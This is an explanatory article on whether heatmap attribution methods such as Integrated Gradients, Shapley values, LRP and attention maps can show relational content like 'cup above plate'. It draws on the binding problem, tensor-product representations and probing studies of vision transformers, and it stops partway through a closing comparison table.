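# Can saliency and attribution methods capture relations in what a model computes?

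## What do heatmap explanations show, and what is relational content?

Saliency and attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They assign each part of the input a number, called an attribution, that measures how much that part contributed to the output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, square patches of it, or the words of a sentence. For a photograph, the attributions are usually shown as a heatmap, a layer of colour over the picture that is warm where the numbers are high. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists half a dozen other names for such a heatmap, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. Many authors call the scored parts "features", but that word now also refers to directions that a network learns internally, so "input part" is the safer term for anything in the input that can receive a score.

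Heatmaps let people check which part of an input an answer came from. In an example from *AnswerMap* (2026), a radiologist reading a machine-written report needs to know which part of the scan it is based on. A location may be enough for a tumour, but when an answer depends on how two things are related, it is less clear what a location explains.

Two photographs show the same pair of shelves. In the first, a cup is on the upper shelf and a plate is on the lower one. In the second, they have switched places. A vision-language model, which takes an image together with text and produces text, correctly describes the photographs as "a cup above a plate" and "a plate above a cup", and a user requests a heatmap for each answer. Each heatmap would typically show two warm patches on a cold background, one shaped like the cup and the other like the plate, in the positions they have in that photograph.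 Two inputs like these, with the same things in the same relation but with exchanged roles, form a role-swapped pair. The user learns from the heatmaps that the cup and the plate mattered. To judge whether the model compared their heights, the user has to know how the numbers in the heatmaps are computed.

### How the standard methods compute a score

The number to be explained, $f(x)$, is usually the model's raw score for the answer it gave. The input $x$ has parts $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of part $i$.

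The cheapest method is gradient times input. It measures how steeply the output rises when part $i$ grows a little, and multiplies that slope by the part's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A word enters a network as a list of numbers, so the product of input and gradient becomes a dot product between that list and its gradient. The gradient only measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss an input's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ receives no credit, even though only $x$ could have raised the output.

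Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes along the whole way from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. Multiplying the average slope, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

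The reference input $x'$ is the baseline. It stands for "this part is absent", and common choices are a black image or a list of zeros in place of a word. With a baseline one can state completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Integrated Gradients has this property, but it constrains only the sum of the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for methods that are complete and also linear (where a model adds up separate functions of its parts, each part's score depends only on its own function), a positive score does not in general mean that raising the part would raise the output, nor does a zero score mean that the output is insensitive to the part. Integrated Gradients scores also depend heavily on the baseline. Because the formula multiplies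 by $x_i - x'_i$, a pure black cup scored against a black baseline receives a score of zero.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present and baseline values replace the rest. Add the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that part $i$ brings when its turn comes:

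$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values are complete, but they take a lot of computation because 20 parts already have about a million subsets, so practical versions use a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of these versions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat an explanation as a small model that adds up a separate number for each part that is present.

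Masking, or occlusion, skips the averaging. It covers one patch $p$ with grey, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } p)$$

This measures whether the patch is necessary given everything else in the picture, so a patch can score zero because another patch makes up for its loss.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output instead. It starts with the output score and hands it down through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit supplied. If unit $i$ has activation $z_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, whose total input is $z_j$, then

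$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $R$ is the relevance, LRP's word for the share of the score. (Real implementations add a tiny constant below the line to avoid division by zero.) The total should stay the same from layer to layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that this holds strictly only when the network has no bias terms, the fixed numbers that units add to their inputs, because these absorb some of the relevance.

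A toy function shows how much the methods differ. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero for each. The output is 1, but it would be 0 if either input were set to its baseline.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Masking, one part at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
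| LRP, splitting products equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LRP, treating $x_1$ as a constant | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same function in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and show that if the baseline moves to $(1, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0, 1)$, because only $x_2$ now changes between the baseline and the input. They conclude that a heatmap has meaning only together with the choices behind it, and the table strongly supports this.

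### Transformers and attention maps

Most current language and vision-language models are transformers, and these offer one more source of heatmaps. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens. In text a token is a word or a piece of one. In images it is a patch, which the model converts into the same kind of vector. For each token the network then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of *From Concepts to Components* (2025), the stream after layer $l$ is

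$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $m_l$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately, and $a_{l,h}$ comes from attention head $h$. The heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Each head computes a query vector for every token and a key vector for every token, and compares them:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

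The rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys, $d_k$ is their dimension, and the softmax turns each row of results into positive weights that sum to one. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in what the head adds to token $i$. This formula doesn't depend on a token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that transformers therefore need a separate positional encoding to register order, and that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave this encoding no score.

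To turn attention into a heatmap, one takes the weights from a single text token to all the image tokens, arranges them in the grid of the patches and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, as *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) describes. A variant called attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema's *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines all layers. It mixes each layer's attention matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the part of the stream that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the results:

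$$\tilde A = \prod_l \big(0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I\big)$$

Rollout uses no information about which answer is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. If a classifier had to choose between "cup above plate" and "plate above cup", rollout would therefore produce the same map for both answers.

Researchers still dispute how well heatmaps track what a model depends on, and recent measurements support those who doubt attention maps. *AnswerMap* reports a test of the model Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. The test measured how often a correct answer changed when the eight highest-scoring cells of an 8 × 8 grid were greyed out. The answer changed 18.8% of the time with cells from the best attention layer and 9.5% with cells from attention rollout, hardly more than the 8.2%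 for random cells. Scoring cells by masking them one at a time did far better, at 48.8%.

Choosing heads carefully can improve attention maps. For each generated word, *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the word's score would fall if a given head could not attend to the image, and keeps only the heads with the largest effect. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. This gives every word its own heatmap, so the caption "a cup above a plate" would have one for "above". Wahba and colleagues can check the map for "sheep" against a hand-drawn outline of the sheep, but it is not obvious what a good map for "above" should look like, since nobody can outline a relation in the same way.

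Researchers can also look inside a transformer with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. As Arras and colleagues stress, the evidence is correlational, and the network may not use the information.

### Relations, roles and fillers

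*A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* (Hafri, Bonner and colleagues, 2024), a study of human vision, describes three features that distinguish relations. A relation holds between things, so an object has to be *below* something. The order of the things matters, since a cat on a mat is different from a mat on a cat. A relation is also abstract, because the same *in* applies to fruit in a bowl and shoes in a box. The title refers to a mistake people make under time pressure. When they search a stream of pictures for a phone in a basket, they respond wrongly to a knife in a cup more often than to a marker resting on a garbage can.

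A role is a place in a relation, and a filler is whatever occupies it. "Above" has a role for the upper thing and a role for the lower thing, and in the first photograph the cup fills one and the plate the other. In the sentence "the doctor treated the nurse", the doctor fills the role of agent, the one who acts, and the nurse fills the role of patient, the linguistic term for the one acted on. "The nurse treated the doctor" has the same words and the same relation with the roles exchanged.

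Binding means representing which filler occupies which role. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, a study of brain scans, set out what a representation must do to deserve the name. It must differ between the cat as agent and the cat as patient, and it must differ between the cat as agent and the dog as agent. They write the bound items with subscripts, so that "the cat chased the dog" becomes

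$$\text{cat}_a + \text{dog}_p$$

Without the subscripts, the two sentences would be indistinguishable, because cat + dog equals dog + cat. Content of this kind is compositional, meaning that it depends on both the parts and how they fit together. Relational content is compositional content whose parts fit together as fillers in roles. A heatmap has one number for "cat" and one for "dog", with no subscript to mark either word's role.

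### Three questions about a map

Whether a heatmap can capture a relation is several questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Does the map change when the roles are swapped?
2. Does the map show that the model used the relation, and not merely the presence of both things?
3. Can a reader recover from the map which thing fills which role?

Some language models respond to which words are present but ignore their order. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) discusses models that take "The doctors visited the lawyers" to imply "The lawyers visited the doctors". Ordinary Shapley values may not reveal this problem. Lu and Datta obtained identical maps for three networks that had learned three different rules, only one of which ignored order.

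The cup and the plate show how different the questions are. We can reduce each photograph to two cells, an upper and a lower one, with empty shelves as the baseline. A model might compute its score by adding 0.6 if there is a cup anywhere and 0.4 if there is a plate anywhere. It would give both photographs a score of 1, so it could not tell them apart. Shapley values and masking both attribute 0.6 to the cell with the cup and 0.4 to the cell with the plate. The map for the first photograph therefore has 0.6 on top and 0.4 below, and the map for the second has these values reversed.

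The map changed under the swap only because the cup moved and its score moved with it. The model never compared any heights, so the change is not evidence that it used the relation. A model that does compare heights can also produce the same two numbers. A deletion test like the one in *AnswerMap* would not tell the two kinds of model apart either, because removing the cup makes both perform worse.

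The roles can't be read from the numbers either. The higher number is on the upper object in the first photograph and on the lower object in the second, so it goes with the filler and not with the role. Someone looking at the heatmap can see that the cup is on top because the photograph is visible under the colours, and they would see it just as well without the colours.

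## Why is it hard for a neural network to represent what fills which role?

A heatmap doesn't show what fills which role, and this information is also hard to store inside a neural network. A network represents an input as a pattern of activity over many units, and a pattern can represent "cup", "plate" and "above" without representing that the cup is above the plate. Neuroscientists call this difficulty the binding problem, and AI researchers have adopted the name.

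Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early neural network called the perceptron, published a small example in 1961. The neuroscientist von der Malsburg retells it in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. Four neurons respond to a visual field. One fires if a triangle appears anywhere, one if a square appears anywhere, one if any object is in the upper half, and one if any object is in the lower half.

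| Scene | Triangle | Square | Upper half | Lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square alone, in the upper half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square above triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle above square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a fifth neuron should detect a square in the upper half. We could wire it to fire when the "square" and "upper half" neurons are both active. This works for a single object, but the neuron also fires by mistake when a triangle is above a square. No other wiring from the four neurons would fix this, because their activations are identical for both scenes in the role-swapped pair (the two lower rows of the table).

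Von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), he had traced it to a gap in the standard theory of the brain, which had no way to express that active cells were related, for example that they stood for parts of the same object.

One solution is to add a neuron for every combination, such as "square in the upper half", but the number of combinations grows too quickly. Ten shapes, ten colours and ten positions take 30 neurons if each has its own, but 1,000 if every combination does. A relation between two such objects has a million possible cases. Von der Malsburg preferred to use timing, with neurons that represent the same object firing in synchrony. Recordings have since provided evidence against this idea. *Beyond binding* (Scholte and de Haan, 2025) argues that synchrony is too weak to link neurons more than a few millimetres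 apart.

Like the fifth neuron, people can match a colour with the wrong shape. When they see a red circle and a blue square only briefly, they sometimes report a blue circle, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that early vision registers colours and shapes separately and in parallel, and that attention then joins them, one location at a time. As her theory predicts, these errors become more common when attention is divided.

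### From objects to thoughts

Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the problem from vision to thought in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, which they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that a duck is on a capybara can also think that a capybara is on a duck. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts and a structure, as sentences do, because the same parts can swap places in the structure. A network with one unit per combination could have either thought without the other.

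Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, though a network might be the hardware that runs a system of symbols. Their opponents agreed that a network can implement such a system. The two sides disagreed about whether anything in the nature of networks leads them to do so.

In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that modern networks generalise less well than people because they cannot flexibly combine information spread across their units. To do this, a network has to divide its input into objects, keep the information about each object separate, and relate the objects to one another. In their example, a network with units for colours and units for shapes cannot distinguish a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear.

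Greff and colleagues also explain why giving every object its own units is a poor solution, even when the network has enough units to do so. If the representations of "red" in an apple and "red" in a pear have nothing in common, the network can't easily compare the two colours, and what it learns about one does not carry over to the other. A good representation has to keep the objects separate and still describe them in a common format.

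### Adding and binding

The same loss occurs when a network represents things as vectors, lists of numbers that it can add. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) use the duck and the capybara to show this in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Two numbers per animal are enough:

$$\text{duck} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{capybara} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

A scene with both animals becomes the sum

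$$\text{duck} + \text{capybara} = \text{capybara} + \text{duck} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

whichever animal is on top. The sum is a good record of a set, since one can still check whether it contains a duck, but it has no order.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simple way to preserve order, which is to transform the vectors before adding them. The upper animal $x$ goes through one fixed matrix and the lower animal $y$ through another:

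$$r = Ax + By$$

Suppose $A$ leaves a vector unchanged and $B$ swaps its two entries. A duck on a capybara is then $(1,0) + (1,0) = (2,0)$, and a capybara on a duck is $(0,1) + (0,1) = (0,2)$. Two dimensions are too few for these matrices to work in general, because a duck on a duck and a capybara on a capybara both give $(1,1)$. With the thousands of dimensions in a real network, random matrices are usually enough to distinguish the cases and recover both animals. Attention heads do something similar, since each head applies its own matrix to the information it adds to the residual stream. Wattenberg and Viégas call the parallel suggestive but not exact.

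Paul Smolensky, co-author of the brain-scan study that wrote "cat" and "dog" with subscripts, had published a more general scheme in 1990. His tensor product gives the roles vectors of their own. Let the upper and lower roles be

$$u = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad l = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

To bind a filler to a role, one takes their outer product, a table that holds every entry of the filler multiplied by every entry of the role. For a duck on a capybara, the two bindings are

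$$\text{duck}\,u^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{capybara}\,l^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and their sum represents the scene. The same steps with the animals exchanged give a different matrix:

$$M_{\text{duck on top}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{capybara on top}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

To find out which animal is on top, one multiplies the matrix by the vector for the upper role:

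$$M_{\text{duck on top}}\,u = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = 2\,\text{duck}, \qquad M_{\text{capybara on top}}\,u = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix} = 2\,\text{capybara}$$

The factor of 2 is the squared length of $u$, and dividing by it recovers the filler exactly. Multiplying by $l$ retrieves the lower animal in the same way. Each multiplication retrieves only one animal because $u$ and $l$ are at right angles, so $l^\top u$ is zero and the other animal's term vanishes. If the role vectors are not at right angles but still point in different directions, retrieving a filler requires multiplying by an adjusted vector instead of the role vector itself.

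If both roles had the same vector $r$, however, the sum would be

$$\text{duck}\,r^\top + \text{capybara}\,r^\top = (\text{duck} + \text{capybara})\,r^\top$$

and multiplying by $r$ could only return the two animals together. Adding without binding is therefore what remains of the tensor product when the roles are indistinguishable.

Binding two vectors of $n$ numbers each produces $n \times n$ numbers, so most later versions of the scheme compress the result and accept some error. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence that trained networks do anything similar. A study of the image-and-text model CLIP was largely negative, while recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, showed some signs of it. Language models appear to use a different method, a shared tag that links an entity to its properties.

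### Why a heatmap resembles the plain sum

Return to the cup and the plate, and imagine an ideal explanation that splits each object's contribution by the role in which the model used it. The rows below stand for the cup and the plate, and the columns for the upper and the lower role:

$$C_{\text{cup on top}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{plate on top}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.6\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

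These tables are a small tensor product and plainly show who is where. A heatmap has room for only one number per object, which at best is the total of the row:

$$C_{\text{cup on top}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = C_{\text{plate on top}}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Summing a row treats the two roles as the same, which is also how the tensor product reduced to a plain sum. The heatmap marks where the cup and the plate are, but it takes those positions from the photograph.

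This argument holds however well the network binds, because row totals would hide even a perfect record of what is above what. To find out whether a network has such a record, one must test its answers or examine its activations.

### Captions with the roles exchanged

Early tests of vision-language models suggested that many of them had no usable record of what fills which role. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark built from role-swapped captions. Given a photograph of a horse eating grass, for example, a model had to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The benchmark had 23,937 such cases covering 48 relations. Another 28,748 cases swapped properties instead, so that a crouched cat and an open door became an open cat and a crouched door. In both sets,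 guessing would be right half the time.

The benchmark tested four models of the time. CLIP, which converts an image and a caption into one vector each and compares them, was right 56% of the time on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP scored 66% and 56%, and it gave a probability of 81% to the caption that had the grass doing the eating. The models were often much better at matching properties to objects. BLIP scored 88% on these and another model, X-VLM, scored 87%, although CLIP scored only 62%. So a model that ties "crouched" to the cat may still fail to identify which of two things is eating the other.

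A fourth model, Flava, scored only 25% on relations. A model that ignored word order altogether would rate both captions the same and score about 50%. Flava must therefore have responded to the order but usually favored the wrong caption, so the label "bag of words" does not fit its result.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the models are trained. Models like CLIP learn to pick the right caption for an image out of many. The wrong captions usually mention different things, so a model can find the right one just by knowing which things are in the image. When they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard datasets, most models became only slightly worse at this task. Training on captions with swapped words improved the scores on relations and properties, which supports this explanation.

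These scores do not describe the models of 2026, but some binding errors outlasted that earlier generation. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which a vision-language model had to describe one cell in a grid of patterns. The model reported "a triangle with an X inside", which combined shapes from two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters supplied each cell as a separate image. This is an artificial version of Rosenblatt's problem, because the model could recognise the shapes but mixed up their places when it had to process them together.

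### Which patches belong together

More recently, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, the networks that supply many vision-language models with their image tokens. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, they trained probes on the networks' activations to decide whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Most pairs do not, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

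| Model | How it was trained | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | To describe altered views of an image consistently | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | To name the main object in an image | 84.2% |
| CLIP | To match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | To fill in hidden parts of an image | 76.3% |

All four are transformers, so the differences suggest that training matters more here than the architecture.

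The form of the probe turned out to be important. A linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. It cannot work properly, whatever the scores are. Let patches of a dog score $s$ and patches of a cat score $t$. A pair from the dog adds up to $2s$, a pair from the cat to $2t$, and a mixed pair to $s + t$, which always lies between them. If both same-object pairs are above the threshold for "same", the mixed pair must be above it as well. The successful probe multiplies the two activation vectors $x$ and $y$ instead:

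$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe compares two patches much as an attention head compares a query with a key. Whether two patches belong to the same object depends on both of them, and the probe can detect this only when it can use both patches together.

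At least in DINOv2, the distinction between individual objects weakens towards the output. When a picture contained two identical red cars, the middle layers represented them separately, but the later layers increasingly represented them as one thing.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information. When they shuffled the part of each activation that the probe relies on among the patches, a standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This is some evidence that the network uses the information, but it assumes that the probe has cleanly separated binding from everything else in the activation, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal link.

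Patches of one object also tend to be close together and to look alike, so a probe might succeed even if the model does no real binding. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) controlled for this in *I Walk the Line*. Their images contained two identical blobs, so appearance could not reveal which blob a patch came from. In control images, they rotated the patches or rearranged them within each blob, which broke up the outline but left the patches in the same general area. Probes still did far better than chance on these scrambled blobs, so nearness explains a good part of their success. They were usually more accurate on the intact blobs, so a continuous outline also helps.

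They then found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when an edge continues smoothly from one patch into the other. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often hurt the probes' performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This explains at least part of how the link between patches comes about.

### Which properties belong to which object

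Knowing that two patches belong together is still less than knowing that the circle is red and the square is blue. Huang and colleagues measure this second kind of binding in bits. Let $O$ be the list of which objects are present in an image and $Z$ the network's activations. The binding information is the amount by which the activations reduce an observer's uncertainty about the list:

$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

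$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about $O$ before looking at the activations $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The researchers estimate $H(O \mid Z)$ from a probe's errors.

The main test used images of coloured shapes. Each image used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and showed 18 of the 36 possible combinations at random locations. Someone who knew only which colours and shapes were present would still have little idea how they were combined. In the test images, the full list of objects carried 39.9 bits of information, while the list of colours and shapes carried only 7.0.

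The network was again DINOv2-Large. It has a token for every patch and one extra token that summarises the whole image.

| Activations | Probe | Share of all binding information | Share beyond knowing the colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention with quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

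The linear probe also adds up separate pieces of evidence. It recovered almost nothing from the summary token about which colour went with which shape, although a probe that multiplies could recover much of this information from the same token. The patch tokens kept nearly all of it, but about half is lost when everything has to fit into one summary vector. Each patch token covers a small area, usually containing a single object, so the object's colour and shape are in the same vector. Greff and colleagues call this arrangement, in which the network separates objects by location, spatial slots.

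This plausibly explains part of CLIP's poor results in 2022, because CLIP compares a caption with a single vector for the image. The caption also has to fit into one vector and may lose its word order there. Most current vision-language models instead pass the full set of patch tokens to a language model, which gives it much more information about the image.

Huang and colleagues caution that a model may not use what a probe can decode. These experiments also test whether a property is tied to one object, as in "the circle is red", while the two photographs of shelves involve a relation between two objects, as in "the cup is above the plate". A network whose patch tokens record a cup at the top and a plate at the bottom has the information needed to infer the relation, but it must still compare the two positions.

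### Does vision need a binding mechanism at all?

Scholte and de Haan doubt that the brain really has this problem. They think neuroscientists created it by assuming that the brain processes colour, shape and motion in separate areas and so has to recombine them. They cite recordings in which the same neurons respond to several properties at once, and their own study of more than 300 stroke patients. The study tested eight visual abilities, including colour and motion perception, and found no consistent link between the loss of any of them and damage to a particular region.

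They believe that vision instead relies on combinations that regularly occur in nature. A ripe apple's colour, texture and roundness occur together, and neurons learn to respond to the combination. On this view, illusory conjunctions occur when an experimenter flashes arbitrary combinations that break these regularities. They also cite artificial networks, which recognise objects well without a separate step for binding.

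The results for DINOv2 partly support the view that the binding problem is a product of neuroscientists' assumptions. Nobody built a binding mechanism into that network, and its patch tokens keep colours and shapes together even in arbitrary combinations. But its summary token loses some of these pairings, which shows that the problem returns when many objects share one vector, so those assumptions can't be the only cause.

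Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre objected in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2025) that seeing coherent objects generally requires binding across separate maps. Scholte and de Haan (2026) replied in a paper also called *Beyond binding*. They kept their view of everyday vision but named two exceptions, saying that explicit binding is necessary when natural regularities do not determine how things are related, and when "a task demands an explicit relational judgment". Judging whether the cup is above the plate meets both conditions, because either arrangement is ordinary.

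The argument is still a useful warning about easier cases. A model that has learned that horses eat grass, and not the reverse, can correctly describe a photograph of a horse eating grass without representing which one is eating.

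## Can one score per input separate "A above B" from "B above A"?

Suppose an image has a top slot and a bottom slot, and each holds A, B or nothing. "A above B" and "B above A" are equally common, so the order can't be guessed from how often each occurs. Model R (for "relation") outputs 1 only if A is on top and B is below. Model C (for "co-occurrence") outputs 1 if A and B are both present, in either order.

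Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, describe the same problem with coloured blocks. If a heatmap highlights a green block and a blue block, they argue, a reader cannot tell whether the classifier needed both blocks or needed the green one to be on the blue one. With R and C we can check this by hand. There are nine possible images, and these five matter most:

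| Top | Bottom | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
| A | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | B | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 1 |

Both models output 0 for the other four.

Take the image with A above B, written (A, B), and an empty image as the baseline. If we add the top slot first, A alone leaves the output at 0, and B then raises it to 1. If we add the bottom slot first, A makes the difference. The Shapley value of each slot is the average over the two orders:

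$$\phi_{\text{top}} = \phi_{\text{bottom}} = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$$

This calculation uses only the first four rows, where R and C agree, so both models get the map (1/2, 1/2). Masking one slot at a time gives (1, 1) for both. The models disagree only about (B, A), and removing things from (A, B) never produces that image. A joint score for the pair, if computed from the same four outputs, would also be the same for both models. Trained models can have this problem too, since Lu and Datta obtained identical maps for networks with different rules.

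The map therefore doesn't show whether the model used the relation. It doesn't show the roles either. If the classifier has a second output that is 1 only if B is above A, the map for that output on the swapped image is again (1/2, 1/2). Both correct answers have the same map, so it can't be used to tell which object is on top. In the earlier example with the cup and the plate, the map changed under the swap only because the two objects had different scores.

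### The same result with Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs models with slopes, so we write R and C as products. Let $a_1$ be 1 if A is on top and $b_1$ be 1 if B is on top, and let $a_2$ and $b_2$ do the same for the bottom slot. Then

$$R = a_1 b_2, \qquad C = a_1 b_2 + b_1 a_2$$

On the straight path from the empty image to (A, B), $a_1$ and $b_2$ both equal $\alpha$, which grows from 0 to 1, while $b_1$ and $a_2$ stay at 0. The slope of R with respect to $a_1$ is $b_2$, so

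$$\phi_{a_1} = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

and $b_2$ gets the other half. C has the extra term $b_1 a_2$, which is what makes it respond to the swapped image. Both of its factors are 0 along the whole path, so its slopes are 0 too and it adds nothing to the scores. Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for both models.

### The swapped image as the baseline

One reply is that an empty image is the wrong baseline. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Shapley values explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$, where $r$ is the baseline. With an empty baseline, they explain why the model responds more to this image than to an empty one. For both R and C, part of the explanation is that A and B are there. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the baseline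 that gives the contrast they care about. For a relation, the obvious choice is the swapped image.

We now go from (B, A) to (A, B) by replacing one slot at a time. After the first replacement the image is (A, A) or (B, B), and both models output 0. R starts at 0 and reaches 1 with the second replacement, whichever slot that is, so its scores are (1/2, 1/2). C starts at 1, falls to 0 and returns to 1. Each slot changes C's output by −1 when it is replaced first and by +1 when it is replaced second, so C's scores are (0, 0).

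This baseline does separate the models, and it also removes clutter from the map. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical images, proves that with an ideal baseline of this kind, Integrated Gradients gives non-zero scores only to parts that differ between the two inputs. A wall behind the shelves would score zero.

But running the model on both images is enough to tell R from C. By completeness, the scores must add up to $f(A, B) - f(B, A)$, which is 1 for R and 0 for C, and we can find this difference without computing any scores. The scores only divide it between the slots, and the division depends on the model's outputs for (A, A) and (B, B). If every training image had one A and one B, the model was never trained on such images, and its outputs for them may mean little.

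In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for SHAP. They consider inputs with two coordinates that are always equal in real data. For a broad class of models, changing a model's outputs where the coordinates differ can change its SHAP scores without affecting any prediction on real data.

We can avoid artificial images by averaging the output over real inputs that match the parts already known. Sarpong and Commey call this average the conditional value. Suppose half of all images are (A, B) and half are (B, A). R's average output is 1/2 before we know either slot. Once we know that A is on top, B must be below, so the output is 1 and the second slot adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the slots can be revealed gives each slot a score of 1/4. C always outputs 1 on real images, so both of its scores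 are 0.

Two more models help compare these choices. Model T outputs 1 if A is on top, whatever is below. Model H adds half a point for A on top and half a point for B below. Both distinguish (A, B) from (B, A).

| Model | Empty baseline | Swapped image as baseline | Average over real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: A on top and B below | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
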